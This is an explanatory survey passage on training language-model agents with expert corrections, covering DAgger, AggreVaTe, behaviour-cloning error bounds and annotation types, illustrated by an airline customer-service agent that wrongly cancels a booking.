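# Correcting AI agents with expert annotations in situations their training did not cover

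## Agents, unfamiliar states and the kinds of expert annotation

An AI agent is a program that performs a task through a series of actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads everything that has happened so far and then writes either a message or a call to a tool, such as a database query. Developers commonly train agents on examples of good work. The agents then do well in situations like those in the examples but often do badly in unfamiliar ones, which are more likely to come up during a long task.

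Expert annotation is one remedy. Someone who knows the task reviews the situations in which the agent fails and supplies what the training examples lacked, such as the action the agent should have taken. Developers then train the agent on these annotations. The idea comes from robotics and driving. In recent work on language-model agents, the expert is often a stronger model rather than a person.

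### The airline agent

Airline customer service is a convenient example because researchers have built a public test around it. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a simulated customer, a database of flights and reservations, a rulebook, and a set of tools, six of which change the database. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) published a revised rulebook that lets the agent cancel an unflown booking only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The cancellation tool does not check any of these conditions, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) calls this an enforcement gap that comes with the benchmark.

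Suppose a customer writes that her plans have changed and asks the agent to cancel her trip. She holds a basic economy ticket, bought a week ago without insurance. The agent takes her user ID and booking number, asks her to confirm, and calls the cancellation tool without reading the booking. The call succeeds. *ACCORD* (2026), which sorts the failures of tool-using agents, labels this mistake "No read", meaning that the agent changed data before fetching the information that decides whether the change is right. The agent cannot simply undo the mistake, because Yao and colleagues' airline tools include one for booking and one for cancelling, but none for reversing a cancellation.

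The field's vocabulary fits onto this case. The agent's *policy* is the rule, in practice a trained model, by which it picks its next action from what it has seen so far. Its *state* is what that choice depends on. For a language-model agent, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the state as the task plus every action and result to date:

*s*ₜ = (*x*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

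Here *x* is the task, each *a* is an action and each *o* is what the agent observed afterwards. A complete run is a *trajectory*. On this definition the customer's fare class sits in the airline's database from the start but enters the agent's state only when the agent looks it up. (Barres and colleagues count the databases as part of the state, which suits whoever runs the simulation better than it suits the agent inside it.)

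In *behaviour cloning*, developers record an expert's trajectories and train the policy to copy the expert's action in each state the expert visited. An expert who received the customer's request would read the booking, see that no exception applies, and refuse. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes the same steps for one of the benchmark's real cases. Because the expert refuses, the trajectories contain no wrongful cancellation and no example of what to do after one.

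*On-policy data* come from states that the agent in training reached by its own actions, such as the wrongful cancellation. *Reinforcement learning* uses such data. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Yao and colleagues give a conversation a reward of 1 if the final database matches the reference outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. The airline agent earns 0, and nobody can tell from that score alone which of its steps was at fault.

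Li and colleagues compare these methods by who reached the state and who supplied the action to learn. The expert does both in cloning, while in reinforcement learning the agent does both and the reward separates good attempts from bad. When experts annotate failures, the agent reaches the state and the expert supplies the action. The DAgger method divides the work the same way, with an expert giving the right action for each state the agent reaches.

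### Two ways into an unfamiliar state

The airline agent reached an unfamiliar state through its own error. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how this usually happens. A small departure from the expert's behaviour leads to a less familiar state, where the policy is less accurate, and so the agent departs further. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute the worst of these errors to feedback, since an agent's decisions become part of its later inputs. A learner may come to rely on inputs that predict the expert's choices very well in the demonstrations but mislead it afterwards. In the airline case, every demonstration that contains a cancellation is one where the rules allowed it, so the next message confirms a refund. An agent that has learned to follow a cancellation with a refund message will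 also send one after a cancellation that broke the rules.

A language-model agent's mistakes can take it into unfamiliar states in two ways, because it reads its own past output as well as the results of its actions. If it wrongly cancels a booking, the database changes and the wrong call stays in the agent's history. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the trajectories of student and expert models on software repair and found that the mismatch grew as the runs went on.

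An agent can also end up outside its training data without making a mistake, because the conditions it works in have changed. For example, the airline may introduce a new fare class, or move to a booking system in which the old cancellation command only puts a reservation on hold. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort such changes into four kinds: changes in what users ask, in the tools, in the results that tools return, and in the whole domain at once. Other researchers use narrower definitions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) keeps the objective fixed and changes only the surrounding software, while *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates new tasks in a known environment from environments the agent has never seen.

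Corrections that solve the problem of drift may not solve the problem of novelty. Let *d*(π, *M*) be the states that policy π encounters in environment *M*. Cloning trains on *d*(πₑ, *M*), the expert's states in the training environment. An agent acting in that environment encounters *d*(π, *M*), and the gap between the two is *covariate shift* caused by the agent's own behaviour. Corrections in the states the agent reaches close this gap. If the agent then moves to a new environment *N*, it encounters *d*(π, *N*), for which those corrections may include no labels at all. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) write in *Learning When to Stop* that if the expert's states in the two environments do not overlap, even infinite labelled data from the first cannot determine the right actions in the second. For example, an airline agent repeatedly trained to check the fare will look it up, but if the fare class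 appears in none of its lessons, the agent will still have to guess what to do.

Goel and colleagues propose an algorithm that runs one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops at the first state where any of a small set of other policies, which fit the demonstrations equally well, would act differently. The airline agent would stop by transferring to a human.

Their result describes the worst case, so it doesn't show what usually happens. A language model has a good deal of general knowledge, and a habit such as reading a booking before changing it could well survive a change of booking system. But evidence from Lv and colleagues suggests that the concern is justified. They trained one agent by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, which by design trains on the agent's own states, and both performed worse when the environment changed. The experiment shows that the problem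 can persist despite on-policy training, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is in general, because it used a single 7-billion-parameter model in a synthetic world of map queries and arithmetic. They also point out that the two sources reinforce each other, since one unfamiliar tool result enters the history and affects every later decision.

### What an annotation can contain

The simplest annotation is a *corrected action*, which an expert can give for the state just before the mistake or the state just after it. Before the mistake, the correction is to look up the reservation. Afterwards, a lookup is no longer enough, and the expert might instead have the agent admit the error and transfer the customer to a human colleague. The earlier correction teaches the agent to avoid the mistake and the later one teaches it to recover, but a training set can have many corrections of one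 kind and none of the other.

In a *takeover*, the expert acts in the agent's place. The expert explains what happened, searches for a seat on the same flight, and rebooks if the customer accepts the price. This produces a sequence of actions with an outcome, so developers can check whether the takeover worked, which they can't do with a single corrected action. Lauffer and colleagues had a stronger model take over software-repair runs at a randomly chosen turn. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert model found and fixed it. The researchers trained only on the expert's part of each run, and only on runs whose final code passed the tests.

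A *critique* explains in writing why an action was wrong. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, collected critiques on this benchmark's airline tasks, using Gemma 4 31B as the annotator. The model reviewed each step and, for a wrong one, wrote a sentence in the agent's own voice followed by the exact action the agent should have taken. For the wrongful cancellation, that might be "I cancelled the reservation without checking that the fare allowed it", and then the lookup call. During training, the mistake stays in the student's context, a fixed message flags it, and the student learns to produce the critique and the correction. The agent gets no such message once it is deployed. All of their corrections are of the "before" version, which gives the action to take in place of the mistake rather than a way to proceed after it.

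An annotator can also simply mark each step correct or incorrect, which locates the *first wrong step* but doesn't supply a better one. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people mark 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories, some of them from τ²-Bench, as +1 if helpful, 0 if neutral or exploratory, and −1 if harmful. Later steps that depend on an error also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated subtask. The cancellation call would get −1, as would a promise of a refund, but a message in which the agent admits the mistake and starts to fix it could get +1.

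None of these annotations establishes what the customer wanted. She asked for a cancellation, but she may have hoped to fly a week later, and would have kept her ticket if she had known that the rules allow neither a change of flight nor a cancellation. In that case, the right rescue is to get her seat back. If she cannot travel at all, only the money matters to her. Because an instruction often covers only part of what a user wants, *AmbiBench* (2026) records the user's true intent separately. In its example, a customer orders a Coke Zero without mentioning that she wants no ice. Barres and colleagues' simulated customers also come with a record of their intent. One wants to book for two people but drop the second if the price exceeds $500, and the agent can learn this only in conversation. Real customers come with no such record, so someone has to find out what they want, and an annotator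 can recommend asking. The labels in *ARC* (2026) include an "Alignment Check", in which the agent restates the request and waits for consent before an irreversible operation.

### Who counts as an expert

The term "expert" covers annotators with very different knowledge. A fares supervisor knows when the airline will reinstate a ticket, while a trained annotator knows the labelling scheme. Fan and colleagues required their annotators to have a computer science degree and a year's experience with language models and to pass a test, but they did not require a background in the customer's business. A robot operator knows how to steer the machine but may be unable to explain how he does it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) used an "expert panel" of two doctoral students and one master's student to verify labels that two models had produced. Yao and colleagues suggest dividing the work, with end users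 judging whether the agent solved the problem and domain experts judging whether it followed the rules.

Results for one kind of expert do not necessarily hold for another, partly because their labels differ. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on 89.1% of steps, while three leading models, now about a year old, matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1%. Models can agree more closely with each other. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report 91% agreement between two models that labelled the same question-answering runs. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared one person with one model and found chance-corrected agreement of 0.43 for one category of behaviour and 0.11 for another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That sample had only 56 steps, and the three projects used different tasks and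 labels, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, agreement between two models is poor evidence that a person would agree with either.

Experts also differ in what information they can see. Zeng and colleagues gave their annotating model the reference solution, the scoring criteria and the customer's hidden instructions. When they withheld these, the average success rate of students trained on its critiques was 7.5 percentage points lower on airline and retail tasks. A supervisor who reads only the transcript, however experienced, is closer to the position of the model without this information. Reference solutions can also be wrong, and an annotator who relies on a wrong one repeats its errors. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found that some reference answers in the original airline tasks break the cancellation rules. According to *Policy Loopholes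 in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a later release, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but still gave opposite answers to two that depend on the same clause.

Finally, an expert's way of working may not suit the learner. Zeng and colleagues trained three smaller models to copy Gemma 4 31B, which bought the right item in 53.1% of episodes on WebShop, a simulated online store. All three then did worse, falling from 24.3–43.1% to 15.0–19.1%, because they kept searching until their turns ran out without buying anything. In robotics, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 simulated agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) and found that the best algorithm depended on whether a person or a program provided the demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones. However, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey,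 cites a 2023 result in which synthesized demonstrations worked about as well as additional human ones.

### The competing views

Expert time is scarce, and researchers disagree about how best to use it. Some would let the agent make mistakes in a simulator, such as wrongly cancelling bookings, and have experts label what it should do in those situations. Others would fill gaps in the demonstrations by adding rare fares and deliberate recoveries from mistakes. In robotics, where takeovers are common, some researchers treat a correction as evidence about which behaviour was good or bad and how much to trust it, rather than as actions to copy. Others focus on the customer, arguing that many failures begin with a request nobody clarified and that the effort should go into finding out what the customer meant. A growing number of projects use a stronger model in place of the expert, which makes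 it affordable to annotate every step of every run. Developers can combine these approaches, but the case for each depends on how reliable an expert's label is in a state the expert would never have entered, and on whether training on it helps in states that nobody annotated.

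## The case for correcting agents in the states they reach

The argument for labelling an agent's own mistakes began with research on video games. Ross and Bagnell (2010) trained programs to steer a racing kart and play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert. Their paper, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a small rate of copying errors can grow into a large loss over a long task. Later that year, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a remedy, DAgger, which recent work on language-model agents still builds on.

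### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let *J*(π) be the expected total cost of one run of a policy π, and *J*(πₑ) the expert's. A cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, averaged over the states the expert visits. In ordinary supervised learning, where one answer does not affect the next question, such a policy would make about *T*ε mistakes, but an agent can do far worse.

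1. Until its first wrong action, the agent has done just what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert visits.
2. The chance that the first wrong action falls on step *t* is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate at that step in the expert's states. These rates average ε, so over the whole run they add up to *T*ε.
3. The demonstrations may contain nothing about the states that follow a wrong action. In the worst case the agent pays the full cost of 1 at every step from there to the end, which comes to at most *T*.
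4. The extra cost is at most the chance of a first mistake times the price of one, or *T*ε × *T*.

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(πₑ) + *T*²ε

With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the chance of a first mistake is at most 0.5 and the resulting loss is at most 50, so the agent loses up to 25 out of a possible 50 on average. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this bound.

In some tasks, an agent cannot recover from a single mistake. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses an old example called CLIFF, in which one wrong action drops the agent into a state it can never leave. If the agent errs half the time on the first step and never again, its average error rate over 50 steps is only 1%, but half of its runs incur the maximum loss of 50, so the average loss is 25. If it instead errs 1% of the time at every step, the expected loss is about 11.

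Errors can also accumulate without a cliff. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. The program is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, which would mean 0.5 mistakes in 50 items. When it reads its own output instead, his formula gives about 9.4.

The worst-case error of *T*²ε applies when the agent chooses among separate options, as a language model does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles in robotics, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. It also proves that no method can avoid this without interaction if the system being controlled may be unstable. However, Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, advises reading *T* as the time over which one mistake can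 go on having effects, which may be much shorter than the full task.

### Labelling the agent's own states

One early remedy for compounding errors was to train a separate policy for each step. The expert demonstrates the first step and a policy learns it. That policy then takes the first step by itself, the expert takes the second, and another policy learns from what the expert does there. Each policy trains on the kind of state it will meet, including states that result from earlier policies' mistakes. But a 50-step task needs 50 policies, trained in order, and the method doesn't work for tasks with no fixed length.

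DAgger needs only one policy at a time. Ross and colleagues' procedure runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset *D* and any policy π₁.
2. In round *i*, mix the expert with the current policy: βᵢπₑ + (1 − βᵢ)πᵢ. At each step of a run, the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ and otherwise the agent does.
3. Let this mixture attempt the task, several times if possible, and record every state *s* it visits.
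4. Ask the expert for the right action, πₑ(*s*), in each of those states, including the ones where the agent did the acting.
5. Add all the pairs (*s*, πₑ(*s*)) to *D*, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, πᵢ₊₁, on the whole of *D*.
7. After *N* rounds, return whichever policy does best on validation runs.

Developers usually set β₁ to 1, which makes the first round plain behaviour cloning. After that, β can drop straight to 0 or shrink by a constant factor each round. The theory requires only that its average over the rounds tend to 0. Leaving the expert some control in early rounds keeps a bad first policy from filling the dataset with situations a better one would never get into. Keeping the old data stops later policies from forgetting what earlier ones learned.

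The expert's label goes into the dataset but does not change the run. Suppose the airline agent, running in a simulator in the second round, wrongly cancels the basic economy booking. The supervisor writes down what the agent should do next, but the agent does not receive this label and goes on to confirm a refund. The supervisor then labels the state after that message, and each later state until the conversation ends.

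In the racing game, a human expert supplied the steering, and each of the 20 rounds was one lap, or about 1,000 labels. The cloned policy kept falling off the track even when trained on more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so under the cloned policy Mario often got stuck when he was right up against one. DAgger added that situation to the training set. Its best version halved the expert's share of control each round and travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. The version in which the expert gave up control after the first round averaged 2,980.

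Ross and colleagues also tested the method on handwriting recognition, where a program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6% when the program was trained on correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger. The previous guess is only a small part of the program's input, so a wrong guess does less harm than a steering error and leaves less for corrections to fix.

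### The linear guarantee

DAgger's guarantee comes from comparing runs in which the agent acts for the first *t* steps and the expert finishes. At *t* = 0 the expert does everything, and each increase in *t* hands the agent one more step until it acts throughout. A handover changes the total cost only if the agent's action at that step differs from the expert's, and it then raises the cost by at most some amount *u*, because the expert handles the remaining steps. If the agent's action differs from the expert's with probability ε per step in the states the agent itself reaches, the *T* handovers together add at most *uT*ε.

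*J*(π) ≤ *J*(πₑ) + *uT*ε

*u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.5*u*. If the expert can correct any mistake at a cost of 3, the agent loses at most 1.5, compared with up to 25 for cloning.

The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε measures different things in the two bounds. For cloning, it is the error rate in the expert's states. For DAgger, it is the error rate in the agent's own states, which are more varied and often harder. An agent that errs 1% of the time on the expert's demonstrations might err 3% of the time on its own runs. DAgger's bound is then 1.5*u*, which reaches cloning's bound of 25 when *u* is about 17.

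The remaining step is to show that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate in the states that policy reaches. A training method is *no-regret* if, over many rounds, the average error rate of each round's policy in the states it reaches comes as close as one likes to ε*ₙ*, the error rate of the best single policy chosen in hindsight and tested on all the same states. Retraining on all the data so far has this property when the training loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. At least one round's policy must do as well as the average, so its error rate is close to ε*ₙ* or lower. Ross and colleagues conclude that after roughly *uT* rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, one of the policies does worse than the expert by at most *uT*ε*ₙ* plus a constant that does not grow with *T*.

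That result assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few per round, their theorem requires on the order of *u*²*T*² rounds, which for *u* = 3 and *T* = 50 is 22,500 before any constants. The kart needed 15 laps, so the theory can't be used to estimate how much labelling a real project will take.

No-regret learning also does not make ε*ₙ* small. Bagnell says that either the learning problem becomes too hard for the model to fit, or one of the policies imitates the expert well over the whole run. *Physical AI* likewise notes that the bound depends on the loss a model can achieve in the states it visits. The proof does not strictly cover neural networks, because their losses are not strongly convex, but Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well in practice even where the formal condition fails.

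### When a mistake cannot be undone

Ross and colleagues note that *u* stays small if the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would otherwise have been in, but that in the worst case *u* grows with *T*. Suppose the airline agent receives a penalty of 1 for every turn in which the customer lacks a ticket she should have. If a supervisor could rebook her within three turns, *u* is about 3. If the flight has sold out, she has no ticket for the rest of the run. A cancellation on the first of 50 turns then adds about 50 in penalties, so *u* is about 50 and the bound is 0.5 × 50 = 25, the same as for cloning.

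The expert can still label the states at the bottom of the cliff, but the labels are useless because no action there helps. Making fewer first mistakes would help, and the agent makes those in states that the expert also visits, which ordinary demonstrations already cover. Swamy and colleagues prove that on some tasks of this kind, an error rate of κ leads to a loss that grows as κ*T*², even when an expert can label every state. To bring the loss back to linear growth, the agent's error rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/*T*, which for a 50-step task means 0.02% instead of 1%.

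Many benchmarks for language-model agents score a run only as a pass or a fail. The loss on a whole run is then at most 1, so a first mistake can add at most 1 rather than *T*, and the bound for cloning falls to *T*ε. In the example, the agent's success rate could be up to 50 percentage points below the expert's. With corrections, the bound is *uT*ε, where *u* is now the largest drop in the expert's chance of success that one mistake can cause. If that drop is never more than 20 percentage points, the agent's success rate is at most 10 points below the expert's. Because the bound for cloning no longer grows quadratically, the advantage of corrections depends entirely on how many mistakes an expert could still recover from.

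Two recent experiments suggest that a strong model can rescue many runs that have gone wrong. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) took states from late in a student model's runs, where the student disagreed most with a stronger model, and let the stronger model act from there. It reports that the stronger model still finished tasks and, in every environment, did better than the student did from the same states. In *PivotOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that failed runs often trace back to one early mistake, and that guiding the student for only a few turns afterwards can restore success. These results concern typical mistakes, whereas the formal *u* depends on the worst one. Typical mistakes still determine the actual loss, since the handover argument adds up the damage from the errors an agent really makes. But the expert in both experiments was a model, and some mistakes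 are harder to undo than others. For example, it is harder to get a seat on a sold-out flight than to restore a tampered codebase.

Whether corrections are worth the effort also depends on whether the agent's mistakes are recoverable. Spencer and colleagues argue that an interactive expert is necessary only in what they call the hard regime, where the model cannot reproduce the expert exactly and the expert never visits some of the states the agent reaches. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, go further and question whether there is a general gap between learning from an interactive expert and behavior cloning. Their analysis measures the amount of expert data in complete annotated runs.

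Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead and reach a different answer. Their version of DAgger, STAGGER, picks one state at random from each run, asks the expert to label only that state, and updates the policy at once. Let *R* be the most reward a run can earn and *C* the cost of one such label relative to one step of an ordinary demonstration. STAGGER has the better guarantee if *C* is well below *R*/*u*. With *R* = 50 and *u* = 3, that means each label costs well under 17 times as much as a demonstrated step. The proof assumes that the expert always gives the same answer in the same state and that the model can represent the expert's policy. On four simulated robot-control tasks, with trained neural networks as the experts, STAGGER often matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier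 tasks.

### AggreVaTe: learning what a mistake costs

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes how this can fail for a driver on a cliff road. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert just holds the wheel straight, which is easy to copy. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately therefore agrees with the expert almost all the time, and a method that considers only agreement may choose it.

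Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), has the student start a run and the expert finish it. The first round uses only the expert. In each later run, the algorithm picks a random step, lets the current policy act until then, tries an action, and hands control to the expert for the remaining steps. It records the state, the step, the action, and the total cost from that point on, known as the expert's *cost-to-go*. The next policy trains on all the records so far and learns to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. An agent trained this way learns that a clumsy message to the customer has a low cost-to-go because the expert can recover from it, while a cancellation on a sold-out flight has a high one.

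With enough rounds and data, the extra cost is at most *T*ε, where ε is now the average amount by which the policy's choices raise the expert's cost-to-go, compared with the best available action. The bound has no separate factor *u* because ε already includes the seriousness of each mistake. Weighting mistakes this way steers a model of limited ability towards avoiding irreversible ones first, though it doesn't make those mistakes any less harmful.

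Collecting this information takes a lot of expert work. On a 50-step task, the expert carries out an average of 24.5 steps for each record, whereas DAgger would get a label from every step. The algorithm also has to try actions the expert would not have chosen. If it picks them uniformly at random, the guarantee worsens with the square root of the number of available actions, and a language-model agent can write practically any message. The takeovers that Lauffer and colleagues used for software repair follow the same sequence, but they do not estimate costs and lack the no-regret guarantee.

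Good cost estimates can help a great deal when they are available. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017), which adapts the method to neural networks, constructs a task on which imitation needs exponentially fewer samples than any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its agents sometimes outperformed an imperfect expert, which an agent that only copies the expert is unlikely to do.

An expert can also cause problems by being more skilled than the agent can become. Ross and Bagnell imagine two roads to the same goal, a short one between cliffs and a long, safe one. The expert drives the short road without difficulty, so the expert's cost-to-go there is low and the agent learns to take it. If no policy the agent can learn can keep it on that road, the agent falls off, although it could have managed the long one.

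### What the theory assumes of the expert

In these proofs the expert is a function, πₑ, that returns an action for any state. With DAgger, a human expert has to label every state of every run, which for the kart meant about 20,000 steering corrections over 20 laps. Spencer and colleagues point out that this is awkward for people, who must react quickly while their corrections have no effect on what happens next. Robotics researchers have since developed versions of DAgger in which the person decides when to step in.

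The function also has to be consistent. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a drone that learns to fly through a forest. When a tree is in the way, the expert sometimes passes it on the left and sometimes on the right. Both are correct, but a learner that fits the average of the two flies straight into the tree. DAgger does not help, because the new labels have the same average. (Their own variant, which scores the drone on whether it swerves and not on which way, got through the forest.)

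Most importantly, the theory assumes that the expert is competent in states it would never have entered. The bounds compare the agent with the expert, so an agent that copies bad advice still satisfies them. To include label errors in the handover argument, suppose the expert's label is wrong with probability η per step in the states the agent reaches. An agent that departs from the labels with probability ε then departs from the right action with probability at most ε + η, and the bound becomes *uT*(ε + η). At 50 steps with a learning error of 1%, a label error rate of 5% raises the bound from 0.5*u* to 3*u*. Most of the possible loss would then come from the expert's errors, and further rounds of training on equally faulty labels would not remove it.

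### Which states the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the states the agent reaches on the training tasks. The kart learned and raced on a single track, so its clean laps are no evidence that it could drive another one. Mario played randomly generated stages, all at the same low difficulty. A policy trained on enough of these should cope with a new stage from the same generator, but the guarantee doesn't cover harder stages with new kinds of gaps and enemies.

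The handover argument still works in a new environment, so the extra cost is again at most *uT*ε. But ε is now the agent's error rate in the new states, which training has done nothing to keep low. If ε rises from 1% to 20%, the bound for a 50-step task rises from 0.5*u* to 10*u*.

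## The case for better demonstrations instead of corrections

Some researchers think experts' time is often better spent demonstrating the task than labeling an agent's failures. On this view, agents drift mainly because the demonstrations were too few, too narrow or too clean, or because developers trained on them with an unsuitable objective. *Physical AI* recommends looking for the cause of an imitation failure in data coverage, training choices and changed conditions at deployment, rather than in supervised learning itself. The racing kart example is consistent with this view, since the expert could have recorded some recoveries without waiting for the kart to fall.

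### Why longer tasks need not be harder to clone

The main theoretical support comes from Foster and colleagues, who studied cloning with *logarithmic loss*, the same loss developers use to train language models to predict text. Training minimises the sum of log(1/*p*) over all demonstrated steps, where *p* is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action at each step. Older analyses of cloning scored each action as either right or wrong.

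Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the expert's policy belongs to a finite set Π of policies the model can represent. Let *R* be the most reward a run can earn and *n* the number of complete demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy satisfies

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(πₑ) + 8*R* ln(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

The bound does not include the number of steps, *T*. If a run can only pass or fail, *R* is 1, so with 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the clone's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 500.

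1. Let ρ be the probability that the agent and the expert disagree at least once during a run. If they never disagree, the agent does exactly what the expert would have done, so the expected loss is at most *R*ρ.
2. Until the first disagreement, both are in the same states. ρ is therefore the same whether the agent acts and the expert looks on or the other way round, and measuring it on the expert's runs hides nothing.
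3. Minimising the logarithmic loss selects the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable. A standard result about this kind of estimate limits ρ to 8 ln(2|Π|/δ)/*n*.

The older bound of *T*²ε is still correct, but it takes the error rate per step as given. The new bound depends on which errors could survive training on *n* demonstrations, and the errors that are hard to detect from demonstrations do little damage. The CLIFF agent that errs half the time on its first step loses 25 on average, but it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the expert's first move in all 20 demonstrations, so training rejects it. Another agent might copy the expert perfectly on 99% of runs and err at every step of the rest. It has the same average error rate, 1%, and an 82% chance of matching all 20 demonstrations, but it loses at most 0.5 on average.

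The result depends on several conditions. If every step can earn a reward of 1, *R* equals *T* and the loss grows linearly with the length of the task. The model must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Training a separate policy for each step makes ln|Π| grow with *T*, and if every step can also earn a reward, the loss grows quadratically again. If the expert varies her choices, the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

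When the experts are human, the most doubtful condition is that the model can represent the expert's policy. A supervisor who bases her decision partly on a phone call from the airport violates this condition, because the transcript alone doesn't determine what she does.

Foster and colleagues also prove that an interactive expert brings no general advantage under these conditions. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where a mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1, and show that every method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times *T*/*n*. In *n*, a run that the expert labels from start to finish counts the same as a demonstration, an assumption Li and Zhang dropped when they counted single labels.

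Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with their theory. The clone's loss did not grow with the length of the run in a simulated walking task or the Atari game BeamRider, but it did in a task that required closing a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert, since longer series require a more complex policy. But the expert in every test was a neural network, and its clone had the same architecture, so the doubtful condition held by design.

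### When an interactive expert provably helps

Replies to this result have focused on that condition. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare the error of a trained model that cannot represent the expert with that of the best policy it could have learned. With ordinary next-token prediction, the ratio of these errors grows with the length of the sequence. A more robust version of the objective limits the growth to roughly *T*, and no objective of the same type can do better. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth, so part of the problem lies in the training objective, as advocates of better demonstrations suspect.

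An interactive expert can help such a model by letting it leave parts of the expert's behaviour unlearned. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert chooses its first move by a very complicated random rule, but a good second move makes up for a poor first one. An agent that learns only from demonstrations has to master that rule. With DAgger, the agent can get the first move wrong and learn the second from a handful of labels.

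*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026), which Foster co-wrote, turns this idea into an algorithm called OVI. It relies on the expert's *value function*, the expected reward after a given action if the expert handles the rest of the run. (AggreVaTe's cost-to-go is the same quantity, with costs in place of rewards.) The value function can be much simpler than the policy. An airline supervisor can word a refusal in many ways, but the value depends only on whether she refuses.

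OVI works through the task one step at a time. The policy learned so far acts up to step *h*, and the expert labels the states it reaches there. The algorithm then finds the value function that rates the expert's actions furthest above the agent's, shifts the agent towards actions that this function rates highly, and repeats. The number of labels it needs depends on how complex the value functions are, not on how complex the expert's policy is. Viano and colleagues prove that no method can get the same benefit from demonstrations alone. Even on two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the number of states. However, OVI's guarantee allows the number of labels to grow with the fifth power of the task's length, or faster if rewards accumulate at every step.

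They also tested the methods on four simulated control tasks, using ten demonstrations for cloning and ten rounds of labelling for DAgger and OVI. The expert was a network with 64 neurons per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well when the student was the same size, but got worse as it shrank to as few as 2 neurons per layer. OVI did well at every size. Its gain therefore came from combining labels in the agent's own states with value estimates, not from the labels alone. This could matter for language-model agents when the student is much smaller than the model it learns from.

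The bound is uninformative when actions are continuous. A clone's steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so the two disagree on practically every run and ρ is close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that errors can grow exponentially in this setting, but also that plain cloning keeps them small if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states around the expert's usual path. The remaining question is how to get an expert to produce such demonstrations.

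### Demonstrations that contain recoveries

One way is to disturb the expert. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse a simple version of *noise injection*:

1. Record some demonstrations, for example half, without interference.
2. In the others, add a small random disturbance to each action before it takes effect. If the expert steers 5 degrees left, the car might turn 7.
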